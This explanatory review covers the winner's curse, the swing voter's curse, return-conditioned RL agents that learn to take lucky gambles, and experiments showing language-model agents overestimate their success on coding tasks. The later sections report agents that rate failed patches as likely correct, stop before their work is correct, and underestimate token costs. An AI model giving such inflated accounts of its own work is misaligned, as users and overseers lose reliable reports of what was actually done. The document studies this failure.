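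A company can use the test to avoid this mistake. Suppose it is deciding whether to make a sealed bid of $60 million or no bid. If a rival bids more, the company gets nothing and pays nothing either way, so it should consider only the cases where every rival bids less. It can safely condition on these cases because its bid affects whether it wins but cannot affect what the rivals bid. In these cases, the rivals' estimates are probably low, which is evidence that there is less oil than the company thinks. A company that correctly added up all the cases would reach the same answer. The mistake is to judge the purchase by the average value over all cases when it will happen only in some of them.

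Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, demonstrated the winner's curse with 419 business students in 12 classes. The students bid on items worth $8 each, such as a collection of 800 pennies. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The auctions had between 4 and 26 bidders. Winning against more bidders is stronger evidence of an overestimate, so students in larger auctions should have lowered their bids more, but the number of bidders had no significant effect on the bids.

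A simpler task has only one bidder. A company's current value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100, and the company is worth 50% more than that to the buyer. The seller knows the value and accepts any bid at or above it. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) reports that people typically bid between 50 and 75. These bidders reason that the company is worth 50 on average, and therefore 75 to them, so a bid of 65 benefits both sides.

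A seller accepts a bid of 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. Such companies are worth 30 on average to the seller and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses 15 on average. For any accepted bid B, the buyer gets a company worth 3B/4 to them on average and loses B/4, so the best bid is zero.

One explanation is that buyers misunderstand how the seller's decision depends on what the seller knows. Eyster and Rabin (2005) developed a model in which a buyer knows how often sellers will accept but ignores which sellers will. In a version of the task where the value can be any number from 0 to 100, that buyer picks the bid with the highest value of

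(B/100) × (75 − B)

The answer is 37.5, which is still well below what people usually bid.

Charness and Levin tested this explanation by removing the seller. Participants made a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards, each with a value that worked like the company's. The winner's curse persisted, so it cannot come only from mistaken beliefs about other people. More detailed instructions helped considerably, but many people still overbid. When the choices were presented as simple lotteries, which required no reasoning about what an accepted bid would mean, about 80% of people chose correctly.

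The evidence from real markets is less clear. Capen, Clapp and Campbell argued in 1971 that the winner's curse explained the oil industry's low profits on offshore leases. Charness and Levin describe a 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, who found that companies made money on average, but that most would have made more if they had reduced all their bids by a constant factor. Experience seems to help, since highly experienced bidders avoided the curse in some experiments. Harrison and List found that experienced bidders avoided it less reliably when they took unfamiliar roles.

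Language models make a similar mistake. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, all well behind the current best. The winner's curse was stronger for all five, as it is for people, when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest. One of the five, GPT-5-mini, had bid almost perfectly in auctions where each bidder knew what the item was worth to it.

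### Voting as if one vote decides

A vote changes the result of an election only if the other votes are close to a tie. A voter who cares only about who wins can therefore ignore every other case. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that doing so can reverse the voter's choice.

In one example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. The status quo is better if the alternative would be expensive, and there is a 90% chance that it would be. At least one voter knows the true cost, and the others know only this probability. Voting for the status quo seems the obvious choice for the uninformed voters.

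Suppose two voters are informed and three are not, and consider one of the uninformed voters. If the alternative is expensive, all four other voters choose the status quo and her vote makes no difference. If it is cheap, the two informed voters choose the alternative, which splits the other four votes evenly, and her vote decides the result. Her vote therefore matters only if the alternative is better, so she should vote for it even though she is 90% confident that the status quo is better.

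If all three uninformed voters followed this reasoning, their votes would defeat the informed voters whenever the alternative was expensive. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's solution, the uninformed voters abstain and leave the decision to the informed ones. If the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter can only do harm by voting. The swing voter's curse is that an uninformed voter can be strictly better off abstaining even when voting takes no money, time or effort.

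Juries that must be unanimous to convict face a similar problem. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each of twelve jurors has separate evidence that is right 70% of the time. If each juror votes only on their own evidence, the jury convicts a guilty defendant only 1.4% of the time. Feddersen explains in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that such naive voting would almost always acquit the guilty.

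When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven have followed their evidence, the odds of guilt are then about 4,800 to 1, even for a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence. That juror therefore has a reason to vote for conviction. But every other juror has the same reason, and if they all act on it, their votes no longer reveal what they know. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that this reasoning can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people.

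This result depends on the rules. Jurors usually talk before they vote, and a single holdout often causes a mistrial instead of an acquittal. If a holdout causes a mistrial, a vote also matters when the other eleven want to acquit, so a juror can no longer infer guilt from the fact that their vote is decisive. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which communication or mistrials make it reasonable for jurors to vote honestly. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

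Voters should also consider cases other than ties if the winning margin affects policy. A vote then makes some difference in every case, so the options no longer do equally well when there is no tie. Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014) find in *The Marginal Voter's Curse* that poorly informed voters still have a reason to abstain, because their votes dilute the information in the result.

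Many people do not reason this way even in very simple elections. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) describes a reduced version of one experiment, in which two computers see whether the true colour is red or blue and then vote by known rules. The computers split their votes only if the colour is blue, so a person casting the deciding vote should always choose blue, whatever their own evidence suggests. In the original experiment, reported in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) found that between 50% and 80% of people voted badly, depending on the feedback they received. According to *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), people had trouble learning from votes they had to imagine, but did much better when they saw the other votes first.

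In their 2023 paper, Esponda and Vespa tested 1,164 people on five problems, including an auction and an election. Some people faced the usual version of a problem, and others were asked to suppose that the event in which their choice mattered had occurred. The two versions have the same payoffs, but between 20% and 70% of people, depending on the problem, violated the sure-thing principle by answering them differently. In four of the five problems, asking people to suppose the event halved the rate of choices that conflict with standard theory. In the election and urn problems, merely telling people that their choice mattered only in that event produced no significant improvement.

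## Experiments with agents told to reach a target return

In 2022, three groups of researchers published experiments on agents that learn from recorded runs and then try to reach whatever return a user requests. When the environment was partly random, these agents often chose gambles that had happened to succeed in the records, and more data did not fix this. The agents did much better when their target depended on their own actions and not on luck.

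### How a Decision Transformer works

The best-known agent of this kind is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is a return-conditioned policy that uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Developers write each recorded run as a repeating sequence of three items: the return-to-go, the situation and the action. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) defines the return-to-go at step t as the total reward from that step to the last step, H:

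rtg_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_H

A run with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 has returns-to-go of 5, 3 and 3. The network learns to predict each action from the most recent items, including the current return-to-go. A user of the trained network enters the return they want as the first return-to-go, and the network produces an action typical of runs with that return. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just earned and uses the remainder as the next return-to-go.

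Ideally, asking for a return of 50 would produce a policy that earns 50 on average. The method appeals to developers because it needs only supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict known answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this avoids an instability that can arise when an algorithm updates its value estimates using other estimates it has made.

### The gambling test

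Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the method on a game with a single choice between three actions. Action a₂ always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles. Action a₀ averages −5, and a₁ gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The researchers recorded 100,000 steps of a behaviour policy that picked each action a third of the time.

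Suppose a user requests a return of 1. Action a₀ never pays exactly 1, so by Bayes' rule the share of a₁ among the runs that earned 1 is

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The agent copies these proportions, so it takes the gamble a third of the time. Its expected return is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

That is better than the behaviour policy's average of about −2.2, but the agent could have earned exactly the requested return by always choosing a₂.

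More data cannot fix this, because the network would only learn more precisely that gambles make up one third of the runs that earned 1. The data also include the losing gambles, but these are labelled −6, so they don't affect what the agent does when asked for a return of 1. A different mix of data would change the result, though not always for the better. If the behaviour policy had chosen a₁ eight times as often as a₂, the agent would gamble 80% of the time and average −1.8.

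### Connect Four and 2048

Paster and colleagues also used two larger games. One is a version of Connect Four in which the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The agent moves first and can always win with perfect play, but it can also try for a quick win by stacking four pieces on the right. A nearly perfect player produced about half of the recorded games, and a player that only stacked pieces on the right produced the rest. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

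In the game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger ones, and a new tile appears at a random place after each move. The agent earned 1 if it made a tile of 128 and 0 otherwise. Its data came from a mixture of a trained player and a random one.

The researchers compared a Decision Transformer with their own method, ESPER, and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the values of actions and is designed to keep those estimates low. The table shows the best average return each method achieved. Each figure is the mean of three training runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

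| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| CQL | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |
| ESPER | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |

The Decision Transformer's score in Connect Four is uncertain. The paper's results table lists 0.80, but its text gives a limit of 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. The Decision Transformer beat CQL if its score was 0.80, but did much worse than CQL if it was around 0.2. ESPER came first in both larger games either way.

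In 2048, using all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve the Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns. The game has a pass-or-fail goal, so requesting a return of 1 matches what the developer wants. Russo's guarantee then applies, so exact copying can't do worse than the behaviour policy. The low score in 2048 is therefore probably due to copying that improves on that policy too cautiously, whereas in the gambling test the request itself was a poor substitute for the goal.

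### Which targets an agent can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which requests an agent can always fulfil. Suppose each recorded run has a label z, such as its return, and the agent exactly copies the actions in runs with the requested label, taking into account everything that has happened so far. Every run it produces will earn that label if and only if, at every step,

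p(next situation | history, z) = p(next situation | history)

where the history includes the action just taken. In other words, knowing the label must not help anyone predict what the environment will do. If the condition holds, the agent's runs have the same probabilities as the recorded runs with that label, so they all earn it too.

A label of "return 1" does not meet the condition in the gambling test, because the gamble a₁ always wins in runs with that label, while its true chance of winning is one half. A label of "chose a₁" meets the condition because it gives no information about whether the gamble won.

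ESPER creates labels that pass the test in three phases:

1. One network sorts the runs into clusters. A second network uses the clusters to predict the agent's actions, and a third uses them to predict the next situation. Training rewards the sorting when it helps predict actions and penalises it when it helps predict situations, so the clusters come to reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was.
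2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions as a Decision Transformer does, except that each run's label is its cluster's average return.

In the gambling test, an ideal sorting puts each action in its own cluster, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. A user who requests a return of 1 then always gets a₂. For Plans A and B from the first section, the labels would be 1.76 and 9.60, so requesting 9.60 would produce Plan B.

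These labels are averages, so ESPER is risk-neutral and offers no extra protection against tail risk. Paster and colleagues add that the first phase is sensitive to training settings and may fail if the third network cannot learn how the environment behaves. In deterministic environments, each run ideally becomes its own cluster, and ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning.

The first version of the theorem used only the current situation and action instead of the whole history. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Dichotomy of Control*. An agent makes two successive choices, each 0 or 1, in an environment with no randomness. One cluster contains the runs 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10. An agent that copies the first cluster but cannot remember its first choice picks 0 or 1 with equal probability both times, so half its runs belong to the wrong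 cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, though they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

### Optimism about other drivers

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines the same problem in self-driving cars. It begins with a choice between two actions, each with two equally likely results. The first action returns 10 or −10, for an average of 0, and the second returns 6 or 4, for an average of 5. Only the first can return 10, so a Decision Transformer always chooses it when the user requests the highest return in the data.

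A Trajectory Transformer makes the same choice for a different reason. It learns to predict situations, actions and rewards together, then searches its predictions for the run with the highest return. The search selects the result as well as the action, so it finds the run in which the first action leads to 10. Exact inference in control as inference also treats luck as something the agent can choose. Unlike exact inference, the search has no explicit penalty for assuming good luck.

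In the simplest driving test, the agent's car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time, the car in front speeds up. The rest of the time, it brakes hard at the last possible moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark. The agent cannot tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The agents learned from about 100,000 steps of driving by programs that ranged from cautious to reckless.

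| Agent | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all the data | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best recorded driver | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, wider search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
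| Separate models, worst-case planning | 78.5 | 100% |
| Separate models, best-case planning | 46.6 | 69% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

When the researchers requested the highest recorded return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. A lower target prevented this, but the researchers had to try twelve values in the simulator to find the best one, 86% of the maximum. Tuning a real car this way would require letting it crash.

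The paper's own method, the SPLT Transformer, learns one model of how the agent might drive and another of how the world might respond. For each style of driving, it predicts the return under several possible responses and keeps the lowest. It then chooses the style with the highest of these minimums. The best-case row shows a control version that keeps the highest return instead but is otherwise identical. It crashed in almost a third of runs, which is strong evidence that optimism about other drivers can cause crashes.

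Worst-case planning goes further than correcting for the chance of failure, because it ignores how likely each response is. It would turn down a small risk even for a very large benefit. It also considers only a handful of predicted futures, four in this test, so a rare accident may not be among them.

The advantage was much smaller in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. On routes through an unfamiliar town, the SPLT Transformer completed 96.3% of trips. The Decision Transformer completed 92.0% when its target was the highest recorded return and 96.0% when the target was tuned. Implicit Q-Learning, a value-based method, did best, completing 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, the SPLT Transformer had 1.9 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.7 for the Decision Transformer aiming for the highest recorded return. The Decision Transformer's collision rate varied widely between seeds,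 but there is no evidence in these results that optimism was a major cause of collisions on those routes.

### Separating choices from chance

Yang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one action has a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and the other always gives a reward of 10. An agent told to reach 100 takes the first action, which returns only 1 on average. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the requested return with a code z that a network learns from each recorded run. The code can contain information about the agent's later actions, but none about any reward or next situation beyond what the history and current action already reveal. Unlike ESPER, the method also filters out luck in the rewards themselves.

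A second network learns V(z), the average return of runs with code z. To act, the program samples many codes and uses the one with the highest V(z). Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) is then the policy's true expected return, so the user no longer gets a misleading prediction.

The proof assumes that the networks are perfect and that the recorded results occur as often as they would in the real environment. Deleting failed runs breaks the second assumption, and the method would then overestimate returns as other methods do. If V(z) contains errors, picking the highest of many estimates also introduces the optimizer's curse.

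"Dichotomy of Control" tested the method of that name on the bandit of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The better arm is rare in the bandit's data, so an agent that copies successes picks each arm half the time. With 1,000 recorded choices, the method came close to the best possible reward in every version tested. The paper also used Frozen Lake, a small grid on which the agent may slip sideways. All the methods performed similarly there when 30% of the recorded actions were random. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Each result is an average over five seeds.

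### Failures relabelled as successes

A similar bias can arise when an agent learns to reach many goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) illustrates why developers relabel failures. An agent must turn one row of n zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step until the rows match. With more than 40 digits, an ordinary agent practically never reaches the target by chance, so it has nothing to learn from. Hindsight replay solves this by relabelling each failed run so that the row it ended with becomes its target.

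Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that hindsight replay causes no bias in deterministic environments where the agent can reach any goal from any starting point. In stochastic environments, the bias can be large. In their example, one action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. With 100 possible places, the jump reaches a chosen goal 1% of the time. But wherever the agent lands, relabelling makes that place the goal, so the jump appears to have worked. They prove that hindsight replay overestimates the jump's value for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to jump every time.

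Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias, because every relabelled run is a success. Their formula for it is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

Here s′ is the next situation and g is the relabelled goal. In one test, a robot can take a short path through a square that has a 75% chance of stopping it. If a robot that gets through always reaches the goal, the fraction is 1/0.25 = 4, which raises the apparent chance of getting through from 25% to 100%. The agent trained with hindsight replay took the short path, while an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning took a longer, safe one.

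Giving each lucky passage a quarter of its weight is not enough to remove the bias, because a stopped robot never reaches g, so the data relabelled with g contain no stopped robots to reweight. Schramm and colleagues therefore add some goals drawn at random, regardless of where the run went. These bring failures back into the data, and a modified set of weights then removes the bias.

The corrected agent learned to wait at a red light that the uncorrected one ran. In another simulation, a robot threw a ball at a target with a 50% chance of wind. The corrected agent succeeded 75% of the time and the uncorrected one 55%, based on five training runs each. A real wheeled robot reached six of ten goals with the correction and four of ten without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

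Other corrections have had mixed results. ARCHER reduces the bias by giving relabelled and original goals different weights. Blier and Ollivier's unbiased method learned to avoid the freezing jump, but its estimates were noisier, and it failed to push an object with a robot arm, which hindsight replay managed. USHER matched hindsight replay on that task but needed about 2.5 times as many neural-network calculations per update. USHER's guarantee requires that the current situation contain everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing test broke this condition because the wind was fixed at the start of each run, but the correction still helped.

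### Newer and larger models

In newer work, users still control these agents by choosing the return to request. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* represents this choice by adding an amount g to every return-to-go in the model's input. In a stochastic environment, a larger g moves the request toward the highest recorded returns, where luck probably played a larger part.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to language models. It suggests that training them on people's preferences between answers, as developers often do, can be understood as conditioning on preferred outcomes. If so, this training could reward luck whenever people judge an answer by what happened afterwards. For example, someone who rates stock tips by whether the price rose will favour some reckless advice. Judging the reasoning behind each tip would reduce this problem.

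Diffusion planners generate a whole run at once by gradually turning random noise into a plausible sequence. A planner that generates situations and actions together while aiming for a high return can include a lucky result in the plan, as the Trajectory Transformer does. Paster and colleagues' theorem depends on the label, not the type of network, so it applies to any model that learns the recorded proportions exactly. A larger model should therefore reproduce the one-third share of gambles more closely.

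Paster and colleagues' simpler network scored −0.05 in the gambling test and 0.56 in 2048, nearly the same as their transformer, which supports this. But the transformer had only three layers, so these experiments do not directly test the prediction on models of today's size.

### Average returns and rare losses

Small artificial environments are well suited to identifying a cause because the researchers know every probability, so they can work out the best action and rule out a lack of data as the explanation. But they included the gambles on purpose, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would meet such gambles in practical work. Most of the usual benchmarks of the time were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem.

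Most of the results are also averages, which can obscure large losses. In the gambling test, the agent gains 1 in five runs out of six and loses 6 in the other, for an expected return of −0.17. Its average return in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR) is −6, compared with 1 for an agent that always chooses a₂. Neither Paster and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report CVaR or a similar measure.

Villaflor and colleagues report crashes as well as average return. Widening the Trajectory Transformer's search raised its average return from 58.8 to 67.3 but caused crashes in 8.3% of runs. The average alone would show only an improvement, and that improvement would disappear if the crash penalty were about 202 instead of 100 and the driving stayed the same.

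Even crash counts are a poor measure of rare accidents. Each agent in the simple driving test had 300 trials across three seeds. An agent that crashed once in 1,000 trips on average would have a 74% chance of finishing all 300 without a crash. The gambles in these experiments also fail often: half the time for a₁ and the braking car, 75% of the time for the robot's short path, and 99% of the time for Yang and colleagues' prize of 100. Plan A fails only 2% of the time, so an agent that preferred it would look much safer in tests of this size.

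## Experiments on whether language-model agents foresee their own failures

Return-conditioned agents never estimate their chance of success, but users can ask a language-model agent for an estimate. In most experiments these estimates have been far too high, and agents that reviewed finished work did little better than those that had seen only the task. When models also had to decide whether to attempt a task, their decisions were mostly sensible given their inflated estimates. So these models considered p, the chance of success, but misjudged it. There is much less evidence about whether they consider F, the value of the outcome if they fail.

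### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of long programming tasks whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Each model attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the project's files but could not run the tests. Before the work it saw only the task and the existing code, during the work it saw part of the run, and afterwards it saw the proposed change.

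*Overconfidence* is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. An agent with good *calibration* succeeds on about 70% of the attempts to which it gives a 70% chance. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to attempts that succeed than to those that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. An agent that solves 35% of its tasks and always estimates a 35% chance is well calibrated, but its estimates do not distinguish successes from failures.

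The table gives discrimination scores, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them. The bug-finding review is a variant of the estimate made after the work.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
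| Discrimination before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| Discrimination after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Discrimination, bug-finding | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimated probabilities of success for failed attempts were at least 70%, but only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

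All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The intervals are wide, since Gemini succeeded only 22 times, so the differences could be due to chance.

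The agents grew less confident as they worked. Between the first quarter of the run and the third, the average estimate of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended up below its true success rate. Confidence dropped by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so a drop did not reliably show which runs to stop. Claude's estimates fell slightly further in the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in the failed ones. Gemini may be an exception, because its discrimination between successful and failed runs rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

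### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

An ordinary reviewer estimates the probability that a patch is correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tested a bug-finding reviewer, which they told to look for flaws before estimating. One patch that failed was meant to add a missing field to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that later code would still leave the field out and gave it 25%.

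Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates, fell for all three models:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Lower of the estimates before and after | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

When a model is overconfident, lowering all its estimates improves this score, even if they separate good patches from bad ones no better than before. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT's fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the prompt only made it less confident overall. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that the search helped these two models distinguish good patches from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, neither model's difference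 was statistically significant.

Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work helped GPT almost as much as the bug-finding prompt did, but it barely helped Gemini. Like the prompt, it mostly corrects a general tendency to overestimate.

Statistical recalibration does that more directly. Platt scaling fits a curve to past estimates and their outcomes, and uses it to adjust new estimates. It cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01. But it leaves the ranking of the attempts unchanged, and GPT's ranking was close to random, so most of the recalibrated estimates must lie near 35%. They can help predict how many of the next hundred patches will fail, but are nearly useless for identifying which ones.

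Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have been more accurate than using the model's own predictions. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. GPT succeeded on 35% of tasks, so a forecast of 35% for every task would score 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. GPT's best score with any of the prompts was 0.31. The same method would score 0.20 for Claude, whose best was 0.26, and 0.17 for Gemini, whose best was 0.51.

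The bug-finding review also cost more, at $0.52 per task against $0.23. Asking several models is no substitute for it. In 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Deciding whether to attempt a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured how well models predict their own success and how well they make decisions based on those predictions. In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to a "very costly mistake". Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would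 fail. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the other two families showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code, and the model could decline. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. With these stakes, the full expected value of accepting is

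p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so a risk-neutral agent should accept whenever p is above 50%. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract.

Each model saw the result of every contract it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier and was accepting about half by the fifth contract, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made roughly zero profit. The models that improved did so mainly by declining more offers, and got only slightly better at telling which contracts they would complete. After nine contracts, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

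Barkan and colleagues then examined whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a threshold such that the model accepted contracts above it and declined those below. Such thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. An agent at its threshold p_T is indifferent between accepting and declining, which reveals how it values money:

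p_T × u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far and u(w) is its utility. Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts only contracts with at least a 70% chance of success. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing the first dollar lowers utility about 2.3 times as much as winning it raises utility. All the models were risk-averse in this way.

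An agent that ranked plans by success-conditioned value would accept every contract, because every one pays $1 if it works. The models declined many contracts, so they were not ranking plans this way. Their losses came mostly from misjudging their chance of success. If a model estimates a 73% chance when the true chance is 35%, its estimate implies an average gain of 46 cents on a contract that actually loses 30 cents on average.

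This evidence has limits. The prompt named the penalty and told the models to turn down work they were unsure of, so they did not have to think of failure for themselves. Because the penalty was always $1, a model that followed the rule "accept above 70%" without considering the size of the loss would have looked just as rational. Each model also gave its estimate and decision in the same short answer, which may have made the two more consistent.

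### Updating over a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming tasks. Ten models worked on 499 tasks, and after every command Barkan and colleagues asked the model to estimate its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

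The Sonnet models quickly grew more confident on the tasks they went on to solve, so at first their confidence better distinguished successes from failures. Then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they were failing too, and that improvement disappeared.

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell during the work, and Claude's fell the most. The estimates came from a second agent, which read the partial run with instructions to look for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues also used harder tasks. The direction of the drift therefore seems to depend on who makes the estimate and how researchers ask for it, which is a reason not to treat a rise or fall in confidence as evidence about the task.

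*Last Step Matters* (2026) studies agents that report their confidence at every step and make up to 80 tool calls. It concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure on long tasks.

### Later models, and training on outcomes

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights at the time, and two much smaller models on tasks done by typing commands. Each model attempted every task 32 times, so its true success rate on each was fairly clear. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. The models in both main studies are now about a year old.

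On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This suggests that part of the stronger model's better calibration comes from its greater skill. If two models both predict 88%, the one that succeeds more often will look better calibrated, even if neither can assess its own ability.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five agent benchmarks, regardless of how the researchers asked for its confidence.

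Training can help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small model whose developers rewarded it for stating confidence that matched the eventual result. Its estimates became more useful without any loss of success. However, it learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail, and a good record of past results would also provide that kind of knowledge.

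### Forecasts of time and money

Overconfident agents usually overestimate how long their work will take, though we might expect them to underestimate it if they were picturing a smooth run with no setbacks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's typical estimate for a short task was about six times too long. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three much newer models to forecast how long they would need for 222 tasks. The forecasts were too long for 83% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 63% with Claude Fable 5.1.

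This does not show that the models expect setbacks. As Garikaparthi points out, models learn from their training data how long tasks take people, but they have no direct access to their own speed. An overconfident agent may also finish early because it stops before its work is correct. On one task in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when told to work for 15 minutes and 100% when told to work for an hour.

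Language models tend to underestimate what their work will cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on 500 programming tasks. Users pay by the token. Each model could inspect the code first, but all eight usually guessed too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

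The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about 2 million tokens. A forecast based only on successful runs would therefore be too low. But the models underestimated input tokens the most, and these accumulate because the agent rereads its whole history at every step, so the underestimates could also come from failing to account for the rereading.

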